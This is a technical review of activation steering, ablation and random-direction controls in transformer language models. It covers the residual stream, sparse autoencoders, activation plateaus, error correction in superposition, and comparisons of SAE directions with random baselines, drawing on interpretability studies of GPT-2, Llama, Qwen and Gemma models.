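# Activation steering and ablation in transformer models: what random and sparse-feature interventions reveal

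## Hidden states, four ways to change them, and how the effect is measured

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change a language model's output by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. Ablation is a related technique that removes something from those numbers instead of adding to them. Engineers use both to control behaviour, for instance to make answers more truthful or less toxic. Researchers use them in experiments, altering one internal quantity and comparing the output with that of an unaltered run to infer the quantity's role.

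*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. The team ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL once on the word "Love" and once on "Hate", subtracted the second set of internal vectors from the first, and added the difference to a run that began "I hate you because". The model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues took successes like this as experimental evidence that models use the information the added vector carries. That claim goes further than the observation, because an edit can change an output for several reasons. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what a transformer holds inside it, how large the edit was, and what the experimenter measured.

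### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The dimension $d$ is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Each layer contains two blocks. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens; the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector by itself. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, which Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write as

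$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}})),$$

where attention also takes in the normalised states of the earlier tokens. The running sum is the residual stream, and the standard account of it is by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory that every module can write to and read from. After the last layer the model converts the final token's state into one score per vocabulary entry, the logits $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these into next-token probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Attention runs only backwards in the text, so an edit to one token's state can affect that token and later ones, never earlier ones.

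In most recent models, the Norm in the formula is RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the length of $h$ does not change the block's input, so each block works from the direction of the hidden state, while the running sum keeps the length. That length tends to grow from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen point out, so adding a vector of fixed size may change the state's direction a lot early in the network but only slightly near the end.

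Layers can communicate through small parts of this space. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into low-rank subspaces (those with few dimensions), which later layers read. One such channel in GPT-2 has three dimensions. Researchers run experiments that remove a subspace because deleting such a narrow channel should be informative.

### Sparse autoencoders

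Single entries of a hidden state rarely correspond to single concepts. Models seem to pack many more concepts than $d$ into the space by giving each one a direction of its own, so that one neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder computes a long list of feature activations from a hidden state, and its decoder rebuilds the state from them:

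$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f, \qquad h = \hat h + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, $z_f \ge 0$ is the activation of feature $f$, and $d_f$ is its decoder direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features. The error term $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the dictionary does not capture. Replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ removes $\varepsilon$, which is itself an intervention, while adding a decoder direction to $h$ keeps $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

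The dictionaries are large. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 131,072 features for a layer of Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions. People or other models afterwards give the features labels, such as "Portuguese text", by looking at the passages on which each feature is active.

### Four formulas

The simplest intervention adds noise:

$$h' = h + \alpha r.$$

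The experimenter draws $d$ independent normally distributed numbers and divides the resulting vector by its length. This gives a unit vector $r$ that is equally likely to point in any direction (an isotropic random direction). The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves.

Projection removes the part of the state that lies inside a subspace:

$$h' = h - Ph, \qquad P = UU^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. With one column $u$ this becomes $h - u(u^\top h)$, known as directional ablation. There is no strength to tune, which is convenient, but the removal holds only at the layers where the experimenter applies it. Later layers may write the same information back.

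Scaling multiplies the hidden state of the last token by a number:

$$h'_{\text{last}} = s \cdot h_{\text{last}}.$$

Scaling the hidden state $h$ by a positive factor $s$ changes the relative weight of the next block's update $u$. With $s = 2$, the block computes the same $u$ as before because it normalises its input, and the new state is $2h + u$, which points the same way as $h + u/2$. Doubling the state therefore halves the update's relative weight, and halving the state doubles it. Scaling by any positive number immediately before a final normalisation has no effect.

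Steering along an SAE feature uses the same arithmetic as the noise experiment:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_f.$$

Only the origin of the vector differs, so a random vector of the same length is the obvious thing to compare it with. (Some experimenters clamp the feature's activation to a chosen value instead.)

### What an experiment has to specify

A formula leaves most of the experimental choices open, starting with the layer. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings, the vector already had an effect when applied at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Its effect declined at later layers.

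Comparisons between models most easily go wrong in the choice of steering strength. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built concept vectors for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and first injected them at the same raw coefficient. Steerability appeared to rise with model size. But that coefficient ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the hidden state's norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength differed between models. They then set the strength as a fraction of the norm, chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts, and scored them on another. They no longer detected the trend, though the confidence interval still allows a moderate one. The share of concepts that passed their test fluctuated between 0.25 and 0.88 across the five models with a hand-picked layer and strength, and between 0.71 and 1.00 with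 the selected settings. They also found that the effect rises with strength, peaks, and then falls as the output degrades, so a single reported "steering effect" describes the effect at only one strength.

The edited token positions vary just as much from study to study. Turner and colleagues added their vectors at the front of the prompt and reported that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, edited every position during generation. The choice matters because the model's later tokens can dilute the effect of an edit made only to the prompt, while editing the generated tokens too renews the disturbance with every token.

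Finally, the source of the direction matters. A contrastive vector is the difference between mean hidden states on two sets of prompts, and it can be computed even when the differences between individual pairs of prompts point in very different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine between these individual differences and the final vector predicts whether steering works, while the sizes of the differences cause little of the unreliability.

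For SAE features, success at detecting a concept is weak evidence of success at steering, and vice versa. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods on two Gemma-2 models, compared features chosen by their labels with features chosen for how well they detect a concept in labelled text. Choosing by detection raised the detection score (the probability that a text with the concept outranks one without it) from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The two can differ because detection depends on the encoder, while steering depends on what later layers do with the decoder direction.

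### How far a vector turns the state

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the hidden state, to any concept vector, and to almost every SAE feature. The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed one. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$ and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and only about one random pair in 700 would have a cosine beyond ±0.05. If the 131,072 decoder directions in the Gemma dictionary were also random, the best match for a random vector among them would have a cosine of only about 0.075.

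A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the hidden state, so the effect of adding it is easy to calculate. If the random vector is $c$ times as long as the state, the two form the short sides of a right triangle. The sum is then about $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$ times as long as the original state and is turned from it by about the angle whose tangent is $c$. For $c = 0.75$, the length grows by a factor of 1.25 and the state turns by about 37 degrees. Normalisation then divides the sum by 1.25, which leaves the original signal at 0.8 of its strength.

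| Added length, as a fraction of the state's | Turn | Original signal after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 37° | 0.80 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 |
| 10 | 84° | 0.10 |

Adding noise therefore also weakens the signal that was already there. When a model fails under a large random vector, the cause may be the noise, the weakened signal, or both. The last row is also realistic. Turner and colleagues found their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector effective at nearly ten times the norm of the state it was added to, and estimated that about 90 per cent of the resulting state came from the vector. The text stayed fluent, probably in part because the vector covered only two token positions.

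Concept vectors need not be perpendicular to the state, so adding vectors of equal length can turn it by different angles. At $c = 0.75$, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the state turns it by 30 degrees, and one with a cosine of −0.3 turns it by 43. This is one reason why some researchers match their control vectors by KL divergence and not by norm. Projecting out a random subspace of $k$ dimensions removes, on average, $k/d$ of the state's squared length, which is less than half a per cent for 16 dimensions out of 3,584. A random control subspace can therefore change the state much less than a subspace of equal size that researchers chose because hidden states vary a lot inside it.

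Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the hidden states of seven models. Classifiers given only a state's direction did about as well as those given the full state, while those given only its length stayed near chance. Length still affected stability. After turning states to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, they stretched them by a factor of 1.2. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect. They hypothesise that a longer state has more room for other information. Another possible explanation, based on the scaling arithmetic, is that later layers' additions count for less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

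### Measuring the change

The most direct measure compares next-token probabilities before and after the edit. For an unedited distribution $p$ and an edited one $q$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the original and edited distributions are identical. If the model originally gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the edit made them equal, the divergence is 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. KL divergence detects changes too small to alter the chosen token, but it does not measure meaning. Probability that moves from "big" to "large" counts as much as probability that moves from "big" to "small". Turner and colleagues found that their anger vector changed the output distribution less than a random vector of the same norm did, even though the anger vector, not the random one, made completions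 angrier.

Another option is to measure the distance between edited and unedited hidden states at a late layer, usually as a fraction of the state's length. This shows whether the intervening layers shrink or amplify a disturbance. It can be misleading about the effect on the output, because a large difference may lie in directions that barely affect the final logits, while a small one may be enough to swap two closely matched tokens.

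To measure behaviour over whole passages, researchers usually ask another language model to grade the text. In *AXBENCH*, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore gets a final score of 0. The score is designed this way because stronger steering made replies less relevant to the instruction in every method tested. Tan and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4 and subtract the score of the unsteered text or of text steered with a random vector of equal norm, whichever is higher. Such grades reflect meaning, but they also include the judge's errors and give little information about how the model produced the text.

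Benchmark accuracy is the coarsest of these measures. On a question with four options, the probability of the right answer can drop from 0.95 to 0.40 without changing the score, if the other three rise to 0.20 each. Accuracy is also subject to sampling error. Aparin and Gaintseva tracked general ability on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and at 70 per cent accuracy the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. The format of the answers can also decide the result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal norm and found a mean standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer encoding and 0.00 with the encoding reversed.

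### Sensitivity, specificity and use

If an edit changes the output, the weakest inference is that the output is sensitive to that direction at that layer and strength. A stronger inference is that the effect is specific, meaning that this direction does something that others of equal size don't. The strongest is that the model uses the direction when it runs unedited. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested all three on the same vectors, and the results differed among the three.

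The experiments used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were turning present tense into past in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test prompt contained ten demonstrations with shuffled answers, so the prompt no longer showed the task. The reference intervention replaced the final token's hidden state at the chosen layer and every later one with the states from the matching correct prompt, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. A single addition of the function vector produced 0.54 of the reference effect in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama.

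The effect was specific to the past-tense vector only in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task had a larger effect (0.67) than the past-tense vector, while a random vector had an effect of 0.18. Had the Qwen experiment included only the random control, the past-tense vector would have looked specific. *Contrastive* vectors can pass quite demanding versions of this test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured a mean gain of 0.124 for them over 109 settings, with gains near zero for random vectors of equal norm and for vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. The paper does not claim that the direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

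For the third inference, Shih and colleagues reasoned that if a function vector recreates a state the model naturally reaches, then transplanting the natural state at that one layer should work, and so should the vector at the natural size. The transplant achieved 0.014 of the reference effect in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. The vectors that had worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. When shortened to that length, they achieved 0.007 and 0.017 of the reference effect. The large vectors therefore did not restore the model's own state at that point.

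The failed transplant is also a reason to interpret null results cautiously. Substituting the natural states at all the remaining layers worked every time, so those states must have contained what the model needed. Substituting only one of them did almost nothing, perhaps because the information was also present at other positions or formed in later layers. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged may have the same explanation.

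With the right task, an experiment can show that a model uses the information in its hidden state. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow sequences of moves through an eight-state system and write down the state after each move. They then edited the hidden state of one written token inside a 16-dimensional subspace, so that it encoded a different system state while the visible text stayed the same. If the model computes from that value, its next answer should be the next move applied to the edited state. The model gave this answer in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one output.

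This test needs a variable whose update rule the experimenter knows. Sentiment, truthfulness and the language of a reply have no such rule, so the evidence that the model uses them has to be indirect, such as whether a vector still works when scaled to the size of the model's own variation.

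## Random noise in GPT-2: small disturbances are absorbed

In an early experiment with random vectors, Turner and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-XL tolerates internal noise in general, since it had stayed fluent under an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector nearly ten times as long as its hidden state. At each token position, they scaled a random vector to the length of the anger vector and added it in the same place, before layer 20. At strength +1 the anger vector is roughly as long as the hidden state, so noise of that length turns the state by about 45 degrees. Over many runs, the noise had little visible effect on the text. After "I think you're", the undisturbed model wrote "right. I'm just not sure how to get there", and the disturbed one wrote "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work".

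Noise with the same norm as the +10 anger vector was enough to turn the state by 84 degrees. It noticeably changed the outputs, but they stayed about as coherent as before. The earlier comparison, in which a random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, used dozens of prompts and an unstated steering strength.

Turner and colleagues used a sampling method that can produce the same text even when the probabilities change. At each step, the model could choose only from the most likely tokens that together held 30 per cent of the probability. If the top token alone has more than that, the model must choose it, so changes in the other tokens' probabilities don't affect the text. Turner and colleagues also added the noise at only two token positions, both early in the prompt.

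Another test in the same appendix suggests that GPT-2-XL does not tolerate every vector of this length. A vector built from keyboard mashing ("fdsajl; fs" minus blank space) disrupted generation at the same norm as the +1 anger vector. Unlike the random vector, it is the difference between two hidden states that the model produces.

### The plateau around real hidden states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied this kind of tolerance in more detail. They ran GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, on ten-token inputs of web text. They disturbed the last token's hidden state just before the second layer and measured the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones.

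They moved the state in two ways. In the straight mode they added a vector as long as the state itself, multiplied by a strength that rose from 0 to 1, which changes the state's length along with its direction. The constant-norm mode changes only the direction:

$$h(\theta) = \cos\theta \; h + \sin\theta \; \|h\| \, u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $h$. The angle $\theta$ runs from 0 to 180 degrees, at which point the state has become its own opposite.

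Rotating real hidden states toward $u$ barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the component along the original direction is 77 per cent of the state's length, and the component along $u$ is 64 per cent. Adding perpendicular noise 0.84 times as long as the original state would give the same direction.

A flat start proves little by itself. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so for small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits it grows with their square:

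$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\Delta z).$$

Heimersheim and Mendel saw the effect in both the divergence and the plain distance between late-layer states. The distance matters because it has no built-in flat start. The divergence does: if the logits moved in strict proportion to the disturbance, as a smooth model's would for small disturbances, a quarter of the disturbance would produce only a sixteenth of the divergence. They also repeated the experiment around artificial states drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. These states match the real ones in their average and their spread along every direction, but the divergence around them rose at once, so neither statistic can account for the difference.

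### Two kinds of random direction

Heimersheim and Mendel mostly avoided plain noise for the disturbances as well, instead moving towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real states. When they tried isotropic directions, the output changed much less, and the curve looked so different that they rejected isotropic noise as a baseline.

The likely reason is that hidden states vary far more along some axes than along others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of real states along the $i$-th principal axis (the axes along which the variations are uncorrelated). In $d$ dimensions, an isotropic vector has on average $1/d$ of its squared length on each axis, while a covariance-matched one has $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 768 axes carry 90 per cent of the variance. Those ten axes then hold 1.3 per cent of the isotropic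 vector's squared length and 90 per cent of the matched vector's. The isotropic vector would have to be about eight times as long to disturb them as much as the matched vector does. Later layers have to respond to what differs from text to text, so most of an isotropic vector probably lies in directions that have little effect on them.

Turner and colleagues used isotropic noise, the least disruptive kind, so GPT-2-XL's tolerance of it may be due as much to the noise as to the model. The damage done by the keyboard-mashing vector is consistent with this. The same problem affects any claim that a direction is special because it has more effect than isotropic noise. Covariance matching doesn't remove every such problem. Because of further baseline effects, Heimersheim later lost confidence in another result from the same study, which was that directions towards other real states leave the plateau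 sooner.

### Error correction in superposition

Heimersheim and Mendel went looking for plateaus because a theory predicted them. The theory concerns superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write the hidden state as a sum of feature vectors,

$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k\, \phi_k,$$

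with $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, $m > d$. Each $f_k$ is 0 or 1, and at most $s$ of them are 1 at any time. The space has no room for $m$ perpendicular directions, so the $\phi_k$ overlap. Take them to have length 1. A later layer that reads feature $k$ by projecting the state onto its direction gets

$$\phi_k \cdot h = f_k + \sum_{j \neq k} f_j \,(\phi_j \cdot \phi_k).$$

The sum on the right is interference. If the directions were random, each overlap would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, and the sum over $s$ active features would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. For 20 active features in 768 dimensions, that is 0.16, against a true signal of 1. A single layer can tolerate this noise, but in a deep network each layer computes from the noisy results of the one before, so the errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers into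 their construction, and show that a fully connected network of width $d$ can then emulate sparse logical circuits of width $d^{1.5}$ (up to logarithmic factors) and any polynomial depth.

Correction needs a non-linear step. Two neurons are enough for a simple version:

$$g(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, x-a) - \max(0,\, x-b)}{b-a}, \qquad 0 < a < b < 1.$$

This function turns every reading below $a$ into 0 and every reading above $b$ into 1, so small errors there disappear. Between $a$ and $b$, its slope is $1/(b-a)$, which is greater than 1, so it enlarges differences. The same function therefore produces both the flat stretches and the steep edges between them.

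A state with $s$ active features of strength 1 has length about $\sqrt s$. Isotropic random noise of the same length has a component of typical size $\sqrt{s}/\sqrt{d}$ along any one feature direction, which matches the spread of the interference already present. A network that can remove the interference from its own features should therefore tolerate random noise about as long as the state. In the constant-norm mode, the existing interference is scaled by $\cos\theta$ and the new noise by $\sin\theta$, so their combined spread is the same at every angle. Only the readings of the active features fall, to $\cos\theta$, or 0.77 at 40 degrees. As long as they stay above $b$, the next layer restores them to 1. An artificial state has no small set of clearly active features. Its readings scatter around their average, and some start so close to a threshold that even a tiny disturbance moves a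 few across it.

The arithmetic fits the plateau in the easier case, but it fits less well with realistic numbers. Heimersheim and Mendel roughly estimate 100 active features out of 20,000, which raises the spread to 0.36. A cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 would then let through about 1,700 inactive features, compared with about 20 in the easier case. Either GPT-2 arranges its features much better than at random, or the mechanism is more complicated than this. Under the theory, noise should also spread thinly over a great many features every time, but when Heimersheim and Mendel fed random directions into a sparse autoencoder's encoder, the number of active features ranged from 10 to 20,000.

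Error correction in superposition can produce a plateau. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examined a toy network with 1,024 neurons whose only task is to remove noise from inputs made of 8,192 possible features, two of them active. Random noise had to be about four times as long as the clean input before the output moved by half the maximum it reaches along a feature direction. This result doesn't establish whether GPT-2 contains anything similar.

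### Would any good predictor do the same?

A simpler explanation assumes only that the model predicts well. Texts that differ slightly produce slightly different hidden states and usually call for nearly the same prediction. A model whose output varied sharply between those states would predict badly, so training favours output that changes little around real states. Artificial states never occur in training, so nothing keeps the output stable around them. This explains both halves of the GPT-2 experiment without relying on superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the plateau result may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

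The two explanations don't fully compete, since one is about why training would produce stability and the other is about how a network achieves it. The mechanism is still unexplained. One possibility is that the disturbance survives to the end and disappears only when the model converts the final state into probabilities. Heimersheim tested this by disturbing the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, and the contrast between real and random vectors disappeared, so the layers in between must contribute. The training explanation accounts for stability under the kinds of variation that similar texts produce, but a turn of 40 degrees towards a random point may lead to states that no text produces, where stability would require the model to generalise.

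Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether plateaus reflect learned robustness without error correction or a mechanism that returns stray activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real ones lie. However, they report that six models respond more readily to candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them, which general stability alone would not predict.

### Stable regions with sharp edges

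If plateaus exist around real states, a path from one real state to another should cross an edge. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) looked for such edges in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers took the last token's hidden state after the first layer from each of two prompts, calling these states $A$ and $B$. They then replaced $A$ in the first prompt's run with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, using 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved for each value.

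As the activations were shifted from those of "The house at the end of the street was very" to those of the same text with "in" in place of "very", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For pairs such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that these regions correspond to distinctions in meaning. The link to meaning is less certain, because when they sorted random prompt pairs by the steepness of the jump, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token and the steepest pairs did not. After a single layer, the last position may still hold mostly information about that token, so the regions could separate words as much as meanings.

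On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened as training went on. In randomly initialised models the curves were close to straight, so the regions come from training and not from the architecture alone. This is equally compatible with error correction and with the simpler explanation, because larger and longer-trained models are also better predictors.

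The regions are large compared with polytopes, the pieces of input space within which every on-off gate in a network keeps its setting. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts that seemed to be separated by a single region boundary. Most of those switches evidently have little effect on the output, so counting the neurons an intervention switches is a poor way to estimate its effect. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with their own method, so the exception may depend on the model version or the measurement.

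### Where the flattening happens

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so an early disturbance stays there unless a later block changes its output in a way that cancels it. Even without cancellation, the disturbance can become a smaller share of the stream as later blocks increase its norm. This requires the later blocks' outputs to stay close to what they would have been without the disturbance, or the error would spread.

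Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated which blocks produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, using pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The plateaus formed gradually across layers, with each successive layer making the flat parts flatter and the edge sharper. How pronounced they were depended mainly on the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement. They then froze one type of block at a time by setting its output at every layer to its average over the path between the two prompts. Freezing the attention blocks hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus.

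Normalisation might also have caused the plateaus, since it rescales every state. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a variant of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm (GPT-2's normalisation step, which also subtracts the mean) and got almost identical curves. This is good evidence that plateaus can exist without it. But other researchers had made the variant by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so a network trained from scratch without LayerNorm might behave differently. The MLP blocks also became most sensitive to their input at the point on the path where the output jumped. Because each layer passes its result to the next, modest differences in sensitivity multiply with depth.

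The freezing experiment shows where the necessary non-linearity is, but not that the MLP blocks correct errors, because freezing them removes most of the network's capacity for any non-linear response. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also attributes the effect mainly to the MLP blocks, and comes closer to observing correction itself. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues fed real and artificial states into the middle layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how much each layer changed the states' length. Real states grew moderately, while artificial states with the same mean and covariance shrank at many layers. A state shrinks only if the layer's update points partly against it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. At the best layer for each model, the change in length ranked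 a real state above an artificial one with a probability between 0.965 and 0.997. As the artificial states passed through further layers, their growth came to resemble that of real ones.

Predicting real text well does not obviously require a model to treat artificial states this way, so the result favours some form of active correction. It is not evidence for or against superposition. Growth is also an indirect sign of correction, since a state can lengthen at the normal rate without having become a normal state. Finlayson and colleagues found that the output changes relatively slowly around artificial states too, which qualifies the GPT-2 experiment. The difference appeared between pairs of states, where a band of rapid change separated two real states but usually not two artificial ones.

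### What a null result leaves open

When random noise leaves the output unchanged, the model tolerates typical directions at that layer, token position and strength. However, the noise tests each individual direction much more weakly than its length suggests. GPT-2-small's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so a random vector of the same length has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ of that length along any given direction. A hundred random vectors could therefore have no effect even if moving the hidden state by a fifth of its length along one particular direction would change the answer.

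The conclusion also doesn't extend to other layers or to repeated edits. Noise added near the end of the network passes through fewer layers that could dampen it, and noise added at every generated token can build up. This may be one reason random vectors change behaviour in some steering experiments.

Plateaus also make null results less informative for named directions. If a change at one small strength has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or it may have corrected the disturbance. Suppose a feature normally has strength 1 and the model restores any value above 0.7 to 1. Reducing the feature to 0.8 won't change the output, even though the model depends on the feature. An added vector that is too short to reach a threshold will also appear irrelevant. Testing several strengths can reveal the threshold.

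## SAE directions tested against random directions

If a model absorbs noise because the noise spreads thinly over many features, a smaller push should be enough to change the output when it is along a single feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be tested by pushing a hidden state along an SAE feature's decoder direction, then along a random direction, and comparing how large each push must be before the output changes. If the model computes with the SAE direction, that direction should need the smaller push.

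The usual measures of SAE quality don't reliably show whether features reflect what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs trained on trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a feature with a sensible label may reflect patterns in the text rather than the model's computation. Comparing a model's sensitivity to SAE directions and random directions doesn't require labels. The results of these comparisons have varied since 2024, largely because researchers kept changing what they counted as a random direction.

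### Three findings from 2024

Jack Lindsey, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On text where a feature was active, he multiplied its activation by $s$, which moves the state to

$$h' = h + (s-1)\, z_f\, d_f.$$

Lindsey tested $s = 0$ (ablation) and $s = 2$ (doubling), measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text, and compared this damage with that from other disturbances of similar size. He warned that isotropic noise was arguably a weak control and also tried a stronger one. He tentatively concluded that SAE features are "levers" with unusual influence on the output.

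Wes Gurnee called SAE reconstruction errors pathological because they changed GPT-2-small's next-token probabilities far more than random errors of the same size. He replaced the model's residual-stream states with their SAE reconstructions and, as a control, moved each state the same distance in a random direction. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE reconstructions. A large gap remained when he edited only one token, so errors adding up across tokens can't explain all of it.

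Only one of the two findings seems to favour SAEs, but in both, a vector from an SAE had a larger effect than isotropic noise of equal length, which is an easy control to beat.

Heimersheim and Mendel used a stricter control, random points with the same covariance as real states. They pushed GPT-2-small's states towards these points and towards the states of unrelated texts, and the output changed sooner on the way to the real states. They reasoned that two real states differ in perhaps a couple of hundred features, so a push from one towards the other is more concentrated than a random push and reaches a correction threshold earlier.

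### A subtraction inside the baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that control. The direction from a state $h$ to a target $t$ is $t - h$, so following it adds the target and also subtracts the original state. If $t$ and $h$ have equal length and cosine $c$, the unit vector from one to the other has a component along $h$ of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

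For perpendicular states this is −0.71, so half of the direction's squared length goes into deleting the original state. If the states have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a quarter still does. An SAE feature's decoder direction has no such built-in deletion, so comparing the two is unfair.

Their replacement, which they called a mixture, is the difference $t_1 - t_2$ between two states other than the one under test. The two states were real in one version and covariance-matched random points in the other. They added vectors just before GPT-2-small's seventh layer, at every token position, on about two million tokens of web text. The vectors ranged in length from 0 to 101, and the average distance between two real states is about 82.

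Directions that included the subtraction changed the output more than mixtures did. Covariance-matched mixtures again changed it more than isotropic noise, but mixtures of real states changed it hardly any more than mixtures of random points. The apparent advantage of real directions had therefore mostly disappeared, which is why Heimersheim later had doubts.

The subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both the real and the random targets in the earlier comparison involved it. Heimersheim and Mendel also ran a constant-norm version, in which every path loses the original component at the same rate, and real targets still had a larger effect. Perhaps this is because a path from one real state to another ends where the model has a settled prediction for a different text, while a path to a random point ends at a state no text produces. A path to a mixture, even of real states, doesn't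 end at such a settled prediction either. If so, the original experiment detected the edge of a neighbouring stable region, which is a real property of the model but poor evidence about individual features.

### What survived the correction

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with the new baseline. SAE reconstructions still changed the output much more than isotropic noise did, but the difference between reconstructions and mixtures was generally much smaller. Before the seventh layer, that difference nearly vanished for SAEs of varying sparsity. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes changed the output more than the mixtures did and sometimes less, and nobody has explained the pattern.

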